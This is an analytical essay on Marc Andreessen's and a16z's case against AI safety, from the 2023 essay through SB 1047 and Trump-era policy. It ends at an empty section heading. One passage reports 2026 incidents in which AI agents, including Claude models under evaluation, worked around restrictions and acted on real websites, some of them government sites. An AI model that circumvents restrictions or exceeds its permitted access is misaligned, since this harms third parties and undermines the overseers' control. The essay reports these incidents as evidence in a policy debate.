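# Marc Andreessen, Andreessen Horowitz and the claim that AI safety is a left-wing threat

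## Andreessen's 2023 essay and its case against AI safety

Marc Andreessen is an American software engineer and investor. As a student at the University of Illinois, he co-created Mosaic, the web browser that became the basis of Netscape. In 2009 he and Ben Horowitz founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, or a16z, which buys stakes in young technology companies in fields including business software, cryptocurrency, biotechnology, defence and AI. Since 2023 Andreessen, his firm and their allies on the American right have argued that the people who warn about advanced AI are themselves a danger. They have described these people as a cult, a cover for censorship, a route to government control and, later, a project of the political left.

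The argument conflates several groups made up mostly of different people. AI safety is work and advocacy aimed at preventing severe harm from advanced AI, including loss of human control and extinction. Its central technical problem is AI alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals their designers or users intend. AI ethics deals with harms AI already causes, such as bias, misinformation and surveillance. Trust and safety is the platforms' term for the departments and rules they use to moderate what users post. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do the most good with given resources. It has funded much AI safety work, and one of its largest donors was Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange collapsed in November 2022.

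The founding text is Andreessen's *Why AI Will Save the World*, an essay of almost 7,000 words that a16z published on its website on 6 June 2023, six months after ChatGPT's release. A week earlier, the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, had issued its *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, in which prominent AI scientists said that risk should be "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and ...".

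Andreessen considers five risks: that AI might kill everyone, ruin society with harmful output, take people's jobs, cause crippling inequality, or help bad people do bad things. He rejects the first four. On jobs and inequality, he uses textbook economics to argue that there is no fixed amount of work and that sellers of a technology want the largest possible market. Even the literary scholar Alan Jacobs, who annotated the essay with hostile notes, grants that Andreessen addresses the question of jobs. The dispute between Andreessen and his critics is over extinction and harmful output.

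### Whether AI can want anything

In the essay, Andreessen calls the fear of extinction a "category error". He describes AI as mathematics and code that people build, own and control. He writes that it has no goals "because it's not alive", and that it will no more come alive than a toaster will. A few weeks later, he explained his reasoning to the technology analyst Ben Thompson in Stratechery's *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI*. He argued that animals and people have a drive to fight and dominate because four billion years of evolution selected for it. AI did not evolve, in his view, so it has what its engineers put into it, and they do not put in a drive for conquest.

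Jacobs has the neatest reply, which is that the essay changes its description of AI to suit its argument. A few pages before comparing AI to a toaster, it promises every child an AI tutor that is "infinitely compassionate" and provides a machine version of infinite love. Yet when the essay discusses danger, it treats AI as only code. Andreessen could answer that "compassionate" describes how the tutor behaves and implies nothing about feelings. But "hostile" and "deceitful" can describe behaviour just as well, so the fact that AI is not alive does not show that it is safe.

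People who worry about alignment see it roughly that way. Point Nine's *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten*, a reply from another venture capital firm that shares Andreessen's hopes for AI, uses the field's stock example, in which a very capable system told to maximise paperclips converts everything into paperclips, including humans. Given a badly chosen goal and enough ability, the system could do this without malice or an inner life.

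Andreessen told Stratechery that he finds this example incoherent, because the machine must be brilliant enough to evade every control yet "so stupid that all it wants to do is make paperclips". He is attacking the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a system's intelligence and its goals can vary independently. Thompson suggested that Andreessen's own view is similar, since he expects superhuman intelligence without a will. Andreessen compared the doomers' theory to Marxist "false consciousness" and cited the fact that anyone can now have a moral argument with a chatbot, which he said chatbots are good at. He is right about that, but skill in discussing ethics shows that a system has learned what people approve of, not that it will act accordingly.

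By 2026 there was evidence on that separate question. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) refers to incidents over several months in which AI agents run by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta intruded on other organisations' systems. In October 2026, Anthropic published its own account, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal and cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

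The 2026 incidents fall well short of what Andreessen said would change his mind. When Thompson asked him in 2023, he said it would take a system that "wakes up one day" and does devious things of its own accord, such as building its own chip plants or hiring a hitman to kill him. But the incidents count against the essay's premise that AI, because it's "not alive", has no goals and stays under human control like any other tool. An agent that finds a way around a barrier to finish its task has a goal in the only sense the safety argument requires, whether or not it is alive. That is still far from causing human extinction, and the incidents do not show that AI will go that far.

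### The cult and the missing hypothesis

After dismissing the danger, Andreessen attributes some accomplished people's belief in it to vanity, money and religion. On vanity, he argues that a scientist who confesses guilt over an invention also claims credit for it. On religion, he writes that AI risk "has developed into a cult". He takes Wikipedia's definition of millenarianism, the belief that a cataclysm will transform society and reward the faithful, and inserts AI terms in square brackets. In his version, the arrival of AI is the transformation, bans and airstrikes on data centres are the dramatic events, and a purified world follows.

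The mention of airstrikes refers to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who had argued in *Time* that states should be willing to use force to uphold a ban on large AI training runs. Jacobs points out that the essay treats Yudkowsky's position as every critic's, though he is "scarcely a typical critic of AI." Point Nine names some of the others the word "cult" would have to include, among them the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Geoffrey Hinton and the physicist Stephen Hawking. It also notes how little of the passage concerns AI. Jacobs agrees, and his objection carries some weight because he sees no plausible way for AI to kill everyone, yet still thinks that shouting about cults fails to answer the question.

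Andreessen responded to the point about the famous names by telling Stratechery that inventors have no special insight into what their inventions will do to society. He said the nuclear physicists who campaigned against nuclear power were "catastrophically bad" at predicting those effects. Thompson asked whether people might say the same of the inventor of a web browser. Andreessen answered, "Oh yeah, for sure", and said he was one voice among many.

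Andreessen makes a better argument within the cult passage. He asks what the testable hypothesis is, what would falsify it, and how anyone would know they were "getting into a danger zone". These are fair questions. A prediction of extinction is hard to test scientifically because nobody would survive a conclusive test to report the result. When Thompson asked him in an interview for the testable hypothesis on the other side, Andreessen replied that today's systems are not seizing their computers and declaring themselves emperor of earth. That test would detect the danger only after people had lost control, so it does not locate the danger zone either. Andreessen also proposed building the technology, testing it, finding the risks and then finding ways to contain them. Much AI safety research fits that description, and Anthropic's 2026 disclosures came partly from such testing.

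### Baptists and bootleggers

The essay takes its most durable idea from the economist Bruce Yandle, who observed in 1983 that bans on Sunday alcohol sales had the support of both Baptists, who thought drinking wrong, and bootleggers, who sold the most when shops were shut. Andreessen retells the story with Prohibition and applies it to AI. His Baptists are people who sincerely believe AI could cause a catastrophe ("strap them to a polygraph, they really mean it"). His bootleggers are chief executives who want rules that only large companies can meet, to drive out startups and open-source developers, who publish their models for anyone to use. He thinks the bootleggers usually win, and cites the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which he says Congress meant to restrain banks that were too big to fail but which left the same banks much larger.

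So far the argument does not require anyone to be lying. The Baptists can serve as cover even if they are sincere and, Andreessen says, even if they are right. Regulatory capture, in which firms shape the rules that govern them to their own advantage, also does happen. *Against AI regulatory capture*, an Alpena News column that revived the case in September 2026, cites the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines for 40 years and never approved a new trunk carrier.

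Andreessen then adds a step that Yandle's model does not contain. He writes that some of the Baptists are bootleggers too, because universities, think tanks and activist groups pay them. He says AI safety experts, AI ethicists and risk researchers "are paid to be doomers". This stretches the model to cover nearly everyone. A bootlegger profits from the rule, but a salaried researcher gets no cartel if the rule passes. If being paid to study a danger discredited the findings, no professional research on any danger could be trusted. Jacobs followed one of the essay's links about people paid to attack AI and found that it led to a group of Stanford researchers who had reported benefits as well as concerns.

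Jacobs also asks about Andreessen's motives. Andreessen gets richer the more AI succeeds, but he never considers in the essay whether his financial interest affects his judgement. He ends it by promising that he and his firm will back as many AI engineers as they can. When Thompson raised investors' habit of talking up what they own, Andreessen joked that all the other guests were no doubt "pure as the driven snow". He later said, more seriously, that an industry has a duty to explain what it is doing. Both men have a point. Most people with expertise here also have a stake, on one side or the other, and Andreessen concedes in the essay that attacking motives is not enough.

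The fullest answer on motive came three years later in Scott Alexander's *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), written after AI companies' calls for slower development had revived the charge. Alexander is a blogger who has long sympathized with effective altruism, so he is not neutral either, but his evidence is mostly dates and names. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, was debating the risk of superintelligence with Yudkowsky in October 2013, when he did not work in the technology industry and Anthropic did not exist. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he said on a podcast that he worried about an arms race between AI companies. Others have risked money to voice such concerns. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign a non-disparagement clause when he left OpenAI in 2024, which could have cost him $2 million in equity. Of the three scientists who shared the 2018 Turing Award for deep learning,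 Hinton and Yoshua Bengio began warning the public in 2023, and Hinton left Google to do it. The third, Yann LeCun, runs a $3 billion AI company and is not worried.

Alexander relies on a 2024 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues for the views of researchers at large. The survey covered 1,580 people who had presented papers at big AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. More than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and 72% wanted safety research to have higher priority.

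The survey belongs to a series run by AI Impacts, whose *FAQ* describes how the 2023 round worked. The team wrote to around 20,000 authors, told them only that the topic was the future of AI progress, and offered payment. About 15% took part, or 2,778 people. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or a similar outcome was 5% on most versions of the question and 10% on one. For one version, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, so a minority of very worried respondents pulls the average well above the typical answer. Worried people may have been more likely to reply, but AI Impacts found that the median was also 5% among respondents who had hardly thought about the subject before.

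The 2023 round of the survey still drew criticism, including Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. The survey team has known links to the AI safety community, and Andreessen tells his readers to watch for such links. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) also found that many technically skilled AI experts have had little exposure to the core concepts of AI safety, so their percentages are closer to guesses than to findings. The survey is therefore a weak estimate of the odds of extinction but rather strong evidence about motive, since for that purpose it only has to show that worry is common among people who are not paid to worry. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a similar result from a newer survey, in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favour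 slowing or stopping work on the most advanced models.

None of this addresses the older half of the argument, because Anthropic could still end up with a licensing regime that suits it even if Amodei has meant every word since 2013. Critics in 2026 have shifted to this argument. *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026), in the libertarian magazine Reason, argues that fear of superintelligence is producing decisions that make AI more consolidated and less transparent. Whether that is true depends on the terms of a given law and whom it exempts, not on how many researchers are sincere.

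### The censorship argument

With the risk that AI will ruin society, Andreessen changes targets. He is now writing about people who worry over hate speech, bias and misinformation, and he reasons from social media, where he claims "a front row seat" (he joined Facebook's board in 2008). The argument has four premises:

1. Restrictions on speech always expand. Once a framework exists for removing even the worst content, agencies and activist groups demand more. The slippery slope is "not a fallacy, it's an inevitability".
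2. "AI alignment" is such a framework. It carries the rules on hate speech and misinformation over from social media to AI.
3. Its backers are a sliver of the American coastal elites, "a small and isolated coterie of partisan social engineers".
4. AI will very probably be "the control layer for everything in the world", so what it may say will matter far more than what people may post.

Hence his conclusion: "don't let the thought police suppress AI".

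Andreessen accepts that every platform will restrict some content, such as child pornography or incitement to violence. His essay claims that such restrictions inevitably grow, but it also mentions exceptions. Gordon (2023), in *‘Don’t let the thought police suppress A.I.,’ argues Marc Andreessen*, identifies these as Twitter and Substack, and notes that Twitter under Elon Musk had reversed many of its earlier moderation decisions. If a new owner can reverse the growth of these rules, it is not inevitable. A milder premise, that such rules tend to grow and that somebody should watch them, is consistent with these exceptions and would still support a warning. Jacobs adds that if the possibility of abuse were enough to condemn a rule, there could be no laws.

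Andreessen bases his claim about alignment on a history of the terms. He says that people who feared AI would literally kill people used the term "AI safety", and that "AI alignment" recently replaced it as the term used by people worried about societal harms. The record doesn't support this, because the people who feared catastrophe used both terms. Amodei and Paul Christiano helped write the 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, and in the 2017 podcast that Alexander quotes, Amodei describes their work as "technical safety". Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 to found a non-profit, the Alignment Research Center, and later put the chance of doom soon after human-level AI at 50/50. Within days of the essay, Point Nine explained "the AI alignment problem" to newcomers as the problem of getting an AI's goals to match ours, and didn't mention hate speech.

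Andreessen's complaint had some basis. Companies do use the same training methods to make a model follow its user and to make it refuse hateful requests. The word "safety" had come to cover both, which annoyed some of those who feared extinction enough that they proposed "AI notkilleveryoneism" as a replacement. But Andreessen used the wrong label for what he disliked, and a reader who takes "alignment" to mean speech codes will mistake a researcher who studies loss of control for a censor.

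Gordon observes that the essay gives no specific example of censorship by AI, although examples of guardrails were easy to find. OpenAI had set up ChatGPT to decline hateful, violent or adult prompts, and Musk was already complaining about "training A.I. to be woke". A federal order took up the same complaint in 2025.

The political left barely appears in the essay. Andreessen names no party and never writes "left-wing" or "woke", and his partisan language (the "partisan social engineers", the coastal elites, the "prevailing niche morality") is all in the passage on harmful output. He uses different insults for the people who fear extinction, calling them Baptists, a cult, and believers in "a conspiracy theory about math and code". In the interview, where his one condition was to avoid partisan politics, he likened their outlook to totalising movements in general and gave both communism and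 Nazism as examples. The essay connects the two groups only by asserting that worry about social harm "branched off from and somewhat took over" the older movement. Jacobs doubts that they are the same people and remarks that Yudkowsky "ain't exactly woke".

Later writers dropped the distinction. In *Who Aligns the Aligners?*, the lawyer Preston Byrne (2026) applies the free-speech argument directly to those who fear extinction. He reads Yudkowsky's demands as "global techno-communism" with draconian state control over speech and publication, and objects that no evidence supports either the predicted catastrophe or so extreme a remedy. This is a stronger argument than Andreessen's, because a ban on training or publishing models would restrict what people may do with code, whatever the ban's supporters think about hate speech.

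The premise about the control layer is the one most AI safety researchers would accept. If AI is going to run everything, it matters enormously who decides how it behaves and whether it then does what they decided. The second question is the alignment problem in its ordinary meaning. The premise is hard to reconcile with Andreessen's comparison of AI to a toaster.

### Misuse and China

Andreessen accepts the fifth risk, saying there is "no question" that AI will make it easier for criminals, terrorists and hostile governments to do harm. He proposes that the police prevent and prosecute the bad uses, most of which are already crimes, and that defenders use AI against hackers, engineered diseases and terrorists. He argues that stopping the spread of AI itself would take a world government with control over every computer.

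This is a reasonable starting point when a person misuses a tool. It works less well when an agent breaks into a system nobody told it to enter, because criminal law generally requires that someone intended the act. Jacobs asks who is supposed to build the defences, given Andreessen's dislike of government. The essay's closing plan gives that job to governments "in partnership with the private sector". Andreessen does rule out regulation, above all of open-source AI, for which he wants no barriers "whatsoever".

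Andreessen writes that the "single greatest risk of AI" is that China wins global dominance in it, because the Chinese Communist Party sees AI as a tool for population control and intends to export it. He proposes the strategy he credits to Ronald Reagan in the Cold War, "We win, they lose", and argues that America should develop AI as fast as it can and spread it through the whole economy.

Thompson asked how racing China fits with supporting open source, since anyone in China can download an open-source model. Andreessen told Stratechery that secrecy is hopeless anyway, because he assumes that Chinese intelligence has penetrated all the American AI labs and gets "basically nightly updates". He was willing to restrict exports of advanced chips if that could keep China some years behind, though he doubted it would hold for long. His answer defends open source but weakens the case for a race.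 If China receives every advance the next morning, faster work at an American lab also speeds up China, and any American lead has to come from something else, perhaps from putting the technology to use more quickly. Andreessen does call for that in the essay, but he never argues there that America would be quicker than China. Four months later, in the Techno-Optimist Manifesto, he made a much broader case for speed.

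## From the Techno-Optimist Manifesto to the Trump endorsement, October 2023 to November 2024

Andreessen published the Techno-Optimist Manifesto on 16 October 2023. It is about 5,200 words long, and Fortune (2023) counted the phrase "We believe" 113 times. Most of it concerns growth, markets and energy. In the short part on AI, Andreessen lists causes of death that AI could reduce, from car crashes to pandemics, and concludes that any deceleration of AI "will cost lives". He writes that letting people die whom AI could have saved is "a form of murder".

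If a treatment arrives a year late, the people who needed it that year do die. But the charge of murder assumes that faster AI saves more people than it kills, which Andreessen's opponents dispute. By the same reasoning, someone who rushed out a system that killed people would also be guilty of murder. Andreessen doesn't count those deaths because he had already dismissed the danger in his June essay.

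The main new element in the manifesto is a list of enemies. Andreessen says they are bad ideas rather than bad people, and that they have been part of a "mass demoralization campaign" against technology and life for sixty years. The list begins with "existential risk" and continues with sustainability, ESG (the environmental, social and governance standards that some investors apply to companies), social responsibility, trust and safety, tech ethics and others. In June he had described the people who feared extinction separately from the people who worried about hate speech. The manifesto puts both concerns in one list with climate policy, and says that many of the ideas behind the campaign derived from Communism.

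Existential risk fits badly there. The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the term into use in 2002, not in the 1960s, and Peter Thiel, the investor who backed Trump in 2016, was an early funder of Yudkowsky's research institute. Still, a reader who already disliked ESG, as many Republican politicians did by 2023, now had a reason to group AI safety with it.

Andreessen calls techno-optimism "a material philosophy, not a political philosophy" and says its adherents are not necessarily left wing or right wing. His views on AI were not confined to one political camp either. Four days after the manifesto appeared, Fortune (2023) compared it with recent remarks by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and found that the two men often agreed in substance. Altman also thought that nobody could settle safety in a laboratory without public use. Unlike Andreessen, he didn't call anyone the enemy, and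 his remarks caused far less outcry.

### Effective accelerationism

The manifesto has a list of "patron saints" in place of footnotes, including an anonymous Twitter account called Beff Jezos. In December 2023 Forbes identified its owner as Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who had worked on quantum machine learning at Google and founded Extropic, a startup that designs AI hardware. Verdon and a few other pseudonymous writers had started effective accelerationism, or e/acc, in 2022. The name mocks effective altruism and borrows from accelerationism, an older body of thought associated with the philosopher Nick Land. Andreessen took the phrase "techno-capital machine" from Land, and he put "e/acc" in his Twitter profile.

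The movement's case for growth starts from thermodynamics. The physicist Jeremy England has proposed that matter driven by an outside source of energy tends, under some conditions, to settle into arrangements that absorb and disperse more of that energy. Living things do this well, intelligent ones do it better because they can look for new sources, and an industrial civilisation with markets does it better still. Verdon and his co-author inferred that the universe favours intelligence that grows and uses more energy, and that people should help this happen. In their July 2022 statement of principles, they call this following the "will of the universe".

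England's proposal is about certain physical systems and is not a law of history. Even if it were, that would not be a reason to want what nature tends towards, since wildfires also disperse energy. The founders say openly that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life", so a future in which machines replace people could count as a success. Verdon is therefore closer to Yudkowsky than to Andreessen on what AI might become. Andreessen sees AI as a tool that people own, while Verdon and Yudkowsky both think it could replace people but disagree about whether that would be bad.

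The movement's followers call people who warn of catastrophe "doomers" and people who want to slow AI "decels", which is short for "decelerate" and rhymes with "incel". They used both words freely in November 2023, when OpenAI's board briefly dismissed Altman and they blamed the effective altruists on the board. The insults are based on how fast people want AI to advance, not on their party.

### What Biden's order required

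Two weeks after the manifesto, on 30 October 2023, President Joe Biden signed the order that turned this quarrel into an election issue. *Executive Order 14110* (2023), published in the Federal Register, covers subjects from immigration to civil rights. The dispute with a16z is mostly about section 4.2, which uses the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to make companies report to the government when they train or plan to train a "dual-use foundation model". The definition, reproduced by the think tank CNAS (2023), covers broadly capable models with at least tens of billions of parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The model must also perform well, or be easy to modify to do so, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health.

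Until the Commerce Department wrote a more technical definition, the duty applied to any model whose training took more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological, such as DNA sequences. The developer had to report:

- its training activities and how it protected them;
- who held the model's weights (the parameters of the finished model) and how they secured them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to get harmful behaviour out of the model.

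Owners of very large computing clusters had to report those too.

An operation is a single step of arithmetic, such as one multiplication. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token, which is a word or part of one. A model with a trillion parameters therefore reaches the 10^26 threshold after about 17 trillion tokens. On 2024 chips, that would have taken something like 70 million chip-hours, or roughly $140 million at $2 an hour. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that training GPT-4 took about a fifth as many operations as the threshold.

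Section 4.2 let a company go past 10^26 without a licence, but the company had to tell the government. Some of the order's defenders understate what it required. Mike Masnick, in Techdirt's *Trump’s AI Oversight Plan Is Everything VCs Claimed To Hate* (2026), describes Biden's programme as voluntary. OpenAI and Anthropic did agree voluntarily in 2024 to give government testers early access to models, but the reports were compulsory.

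### The Little Tech Agenda

In December 2023 Horowitz announced that a16z would enter politics as "non-partisan, one issue voters" for technology. Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) set out the firm's programme in *The Little Tech Agenda*, published on 5 July 2024. They call bad government policy the greatest threat to startups, which they name Little Tech in contrast to the large incumbents. They promise to support or oppose politicians based only on how politicians treat startups, "regardless of party".

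They list six grievances and give AI regulation one sentence. After complaining that agencies have used investigations, prosecutions and threats to hobble the blockchain industry, they add that agencies are getting permission "to do the same to Artificial Intelligence". The other four grievances are banks dropping startups as customers, blocked acquisitions, defence contracts that favour incumbents, and a proposed tax on unrealised capital gains, which they say "would absolutely kill" startups and venture capital. They mention AI again only when describing their hopes for its use in factories and weapons.

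The agenda blames incumbents who capture regulators, the bootleggers of the June essay. It doesn't mention the essay's Baptists, a cult, doomers or the left. At least one of its requests, for more high-skilled immigration, fit awkwardly with Trump's campaign.

### The July podcast

Eleven days later, and three days after a gunman tried to kill Trump, the two partners endorsed him on their podcast. The chapter list of The Ben & Marc Show (2024) shows about 20 minutes on AI, 15 on crypto and 13 on taxes, in an episode of an hour and a half. Although AI got more time than taxes, Andreessen said a tax proposal had decided him. Fortune (2024) quotes him calling the proposal, a 25% annual levy on the unrealised gains of people worth more than $100 million, "the final straw for me". Founders would owe cash on shares they could not easily sell, and he thought firms like his would cease to exist.

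On AI, he argued that the order would create "an OPEC of AI", a cartel of the few companies able to comply. He also argued that it threatened mathematics, because a government that regulates a technology rather than its uses ends up regulating calculation. He said that when he and Horowitz raised this with the Biden administration, officials replied that the government had classified whole areas of physics in the nuclear era and could do the same to any area of maths "leading in a bad direction". He said he couldn't tolerate the idea of linear algebra becoming a state secret.

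Section 4.2 supports neither accusation. It did not classify any mathematics or cap computation. Its heaviest duties fell on companies able to spend $100 million or more on a training run, so a startup below that level had no reports to file under the general threshold. A cartel normally burdens newcomers and exempts incumbents. The administration also did not act against open-source AI, which a16z most wanted to protect. The order had commissioned a study of models with freely available weights. Two weeks after the podcast, NTIA, a Commerce Department agency, reported that there was not enough evidence to justify restricting them, though it recommended keeping the option open.

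The threshold was also well above the best-known model of the day. By Epoch AI's estimate, a company could have trained another GPT-4 without having to report it under the general rule, so the requirement was hardly a severe burden on small firms. The partners had a stronger objection to counting operations, which is a crude way to judge danger because it measures the computation used to train a model rather than what the model can do. The order also let the Commerce Department change the threshold, which critics could fairly read as a power to tighten it.

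Andreessen then read out the AI plank of the Republican platform, and Masnick transcribes the passage in Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* (2026). In his transcript, the platform promises to repeal an order that "imposes radical ideas" on AI. The published wording, which the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #39* quotes, is "Radical Leftwing ideas". Andreessen may have softened it as he read, or the transcript may be loose. Neither the manifesto nor the agenda had called AI safety left-wing. The Republican platform applied the term to the whole order, although it fits the section on equity and civil rights better than the reports on red-team tests.

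J.D. Vance, whom Trump had chosen as his running mate the day before, made a narrower claim. According to the Center for AI Safety, he defended open models as the best protection against left-wing bias in AI. This was a partisan version of the 2023 censorship argument, and it concerned what chatbots tell people rather than extinction. Vance also made the nonpartisan bootlegger argument, accusing large technology companies of exaggerating AI's risks to get rules that would stifle competition.

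Horowitz then said Trump had told them over dinner about ten days earlier that "AI is very scary, but we absolutely have to win", because a world in which China won would be very bad. Horowitz thought this simple view was more correct than the White House's complicated one. He compared Biden's approach to outlawing cars because somebody might one day build a 500-mile-an-hour car that nobody can control. He said that nobody had built anything on the way to sentience, and that regulation should wait until something happened that needed it.

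Biden's order asked the developers of the most powerful AI models for their safety test results, but it did not ban the technology. A government that preferred to wait before regulating could use those results to decide when to act. As Horowitz quotes him, Trump thought the danger was real but ranked it below losing to China. That left him room to restrict AI models later, as he did in 2026.

Masnick thinks none of this was about policy. He points to the time the partners spent complaining that Biden would not see them and that Gary Gensler, who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, had turned down at least half a dozen requests to meet, while Trump gave them three hours at his golf club. Access plainly mattered to them. But they had met Biden's chief of staff, national security adviser and commerce secretary, and wanting more access doesn't rule out believing in the policies they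 lobbied for. Masnick's main source on motive is another investor, Jason Calacanis, who was explaining Silicon Valley in general. The evidence fits a mixture of principle, money and pride, but doesn't show how much each mattered.

### The meetings with Biden's officials

The order's text gives so little support to the fear of a state-run cartel that the fear depends on what officials said in private. Andreessen expanded his account of those conversations after the election. The Washington Examiner's *Why this tech billionaire left a White House meeting last spring* quotes him telling the podcaster Joe Rogan that meetings in the spring of 2024 were "the most alarming meetings I've ever been in". He said officials had described a future with a small number of large AI companies under complete government control, and had told him not to bother with startups. He endorsed Trump months after the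 meetings, not immediately after walking out as the Examiner has it, and said at the time of the endorsement that the tax had tipped his decision.

The story could still be true. He had already told the part about classified physics in July, and an official could well have predicted, as many people in the industry did, that only a few firms would be able to afford the largest models. Such a prediction can sound like a plan to a startup investor. But section 5.3 of the order directed agencies to promote competition in AI and to open opportunities for small businesses and entrepreneurs.

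The best-known rebuttal came from Altman. Bari Weiss, who had interviewed Andreessen for her outlet The Free Press, asked Altman about Andreessen's account, according to Fox Business' *ChatGPT CEO talks Elon Musk feud, criticizes Biden admin AI regulation*. TechCrunch's headline on his reply said that he disputed it. Altman isn't a neutral witness, since he runs one of the companies that such a cartel would have protected. The account still rests on Andreessen's word, which isn't enough evidence to treat government control as Biden's policy.

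Andreessen's explanation for switching sides was also less about the left than its reception suggests. The Free Press introduced *Marc Andreessen on AI, Tech, Censorship, and Dining with Trump* as covering his views on "the left's war on Silicon Valley", which is the outlet's phrase. He had supported Democrats from Bill Clinton in 1996 to Hillary Clinton in 2016 before giving at least $4.5 million to super PACs that backed Trump. He did accuse the Biden administration of "seething contempt" for technology. But he drew his theory from James Burnham, the former Trotskyist who wrote *The Managerial Revolution* and argued that communism, fascism and liberalism had all produced a class of experts who presume to steer society. That attack on elites would apply just as well to a Republican administration that let experts decide which AI models the public may use.

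### California's SB 1047

During the presidential campaign, California's legislature considered a bill stricter than anything in Biden's order, and party had little to do with who supported or opposed it. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced the bill, SB 1047, in February 2024. Its final version covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut the model down, and hire outside auditors. The state could have sued them if a failure to take reasonable care led to mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage.

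The state senate passed an early version of the bill by 32 votes to 1, so at most one Republican senator voted against it. Opposition then organised, with a16z's chief legal officer writing to Wiener against the bill and Martin Casado, a partner at the firm, opposing it in public. At a Fortune conference that December, Casado said such rules were "a paradigmatic shift" from 30 to 40 years of policy (Fortune, 2024). A commentary in Fortune (2024) a few days later explained the reasoning. It argued that lawmakers should take a new approach only once they understand the marginal risk of AI, meaning the risk it adds to that of existing computer systems. It also recalled that many people had thought GPT-2, a feeble model by later standards, too dangerous to release. This is a respectable argument, and it doesn't depend on calling AI safety a cult or left-wing. Its weakness is that measuring marginal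 risk requires the kind of test results that Biden's order collected.

OpenAI, Google and Meta also opposed the bill, which is hard to reconcile with the bootlegger theory that the largest companies want the rules. Anthropic came closest to fitting the theory, since it asked for amendments and then judged that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Among Democrats, Nancy Pelosi called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed", and eight of California's Democratic members of Congress asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto it. Elon Musk, who had endorsed Trump in July, said that California should probably pass it, as did Hinton and Bengio.

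People on both sides of the bill had money at stake. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who wrote an influential article against it, ran a startup in which a16z had invested. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored the bill while the centre's director, Dan Hendrycks, held shares in a new company that sold AI safety testing. He gave up the shares after critics noticed them.

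The legislature passed the bill in August, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. The veto was a victory for a16z, though it came from a Democrat and the firm had just campaigned against his party. Newsom's reason was nearly the opposite of a16z's. He wrote that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security" because it regulated only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might prove as dangerous.

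The firm also did not act as if it were at war with the left. In October, Horowitz told his staff that he and his wife would also donate to groups backing Kamala Harris, a friend of theirs. On election day, in *New AI Policy Update on Safety, Censorship & Unexpected Risks*, Horowitz and Andreessen (2024) discussed a joint statement they had made with the heads of Microsoft, one of the largest incumbents, and said it was "time to find common ground". A week later, after Trump's win, Horowitz and Andreessen (2024) still stressed the importance of bipartisan support in *Trump is About to Change Everything For Tech Startups*. Trump rescinded Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

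## The argument in government and in campaign spending, 2025 to August 2026

Trump's repeal of Biden's order removed safety rules that required companies to report large training runs and red-team results to the government. Three days later, on 23 January 2025, he signed a second order, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. It told officials to review what agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind anything that stood in the way of American dominance in AI. It also commissioned an action plan within 180 days. The only fault Trump named in AI systems themselves was political. He wrote that Americans must develop systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas", though Government Technology noted that the order left the meaning of bias unclear. He did not mention extinction, loss of control or the people who worry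 about them.

Two investors took charge of the administration's AI policy. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and podcaster, became Trump's special adviser for AI and crypto. Sriram Krishnan, until recently a partner at a16z, joined the White House as a senior adviser on AI.

### Vance in Paris

Vice President Vance attacked both targets on 11 February 2025, at an international summit whose first meeting, two years earlier, had been a conference on AI safety. He told the audience that he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety, according to the transcript, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (Vance, 2025). "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety", he said, but by building power plants and chip factories.

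Vance's argument against safety rules was the "bootlegger" half of Andreessen's 2023 essay, that some companies support regulation because they stand to profit from it. He said those demanding the most aggressive regulation were very often firms that already dominated the market. When a "massive incumbent" asks for safety rules, he said, governments should ask whom the rules would benefit. In a16z's vocabulary, he promised a level playing field for "big tech, little tech" and everyone else. His suspicion had some basis, since Altman had asked the Senate for a licensing agency in 2023. But only months before the speech, OpenAI, Google and Meta had all opposed California's AI safety bill, SB 1047.

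Vance made a separate argument about bias, recalling image generators that had drawn George Washington as black and American soldiers of the First World War as women. Andreessen's essay had lacked examples of this kind. Google had tuned its image model to show a diverse range of people, and the model did so even where the result was historically inaccurate. Nobody had asked for this tuning as a way to prevent a catastrophe, and Vance didn't claim that anyone had. He also didn't call the people who fear extinction left-wing. Near the end he added that "all concerns about safety" do not "go out the window".

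### "Woke AI" and the state laws

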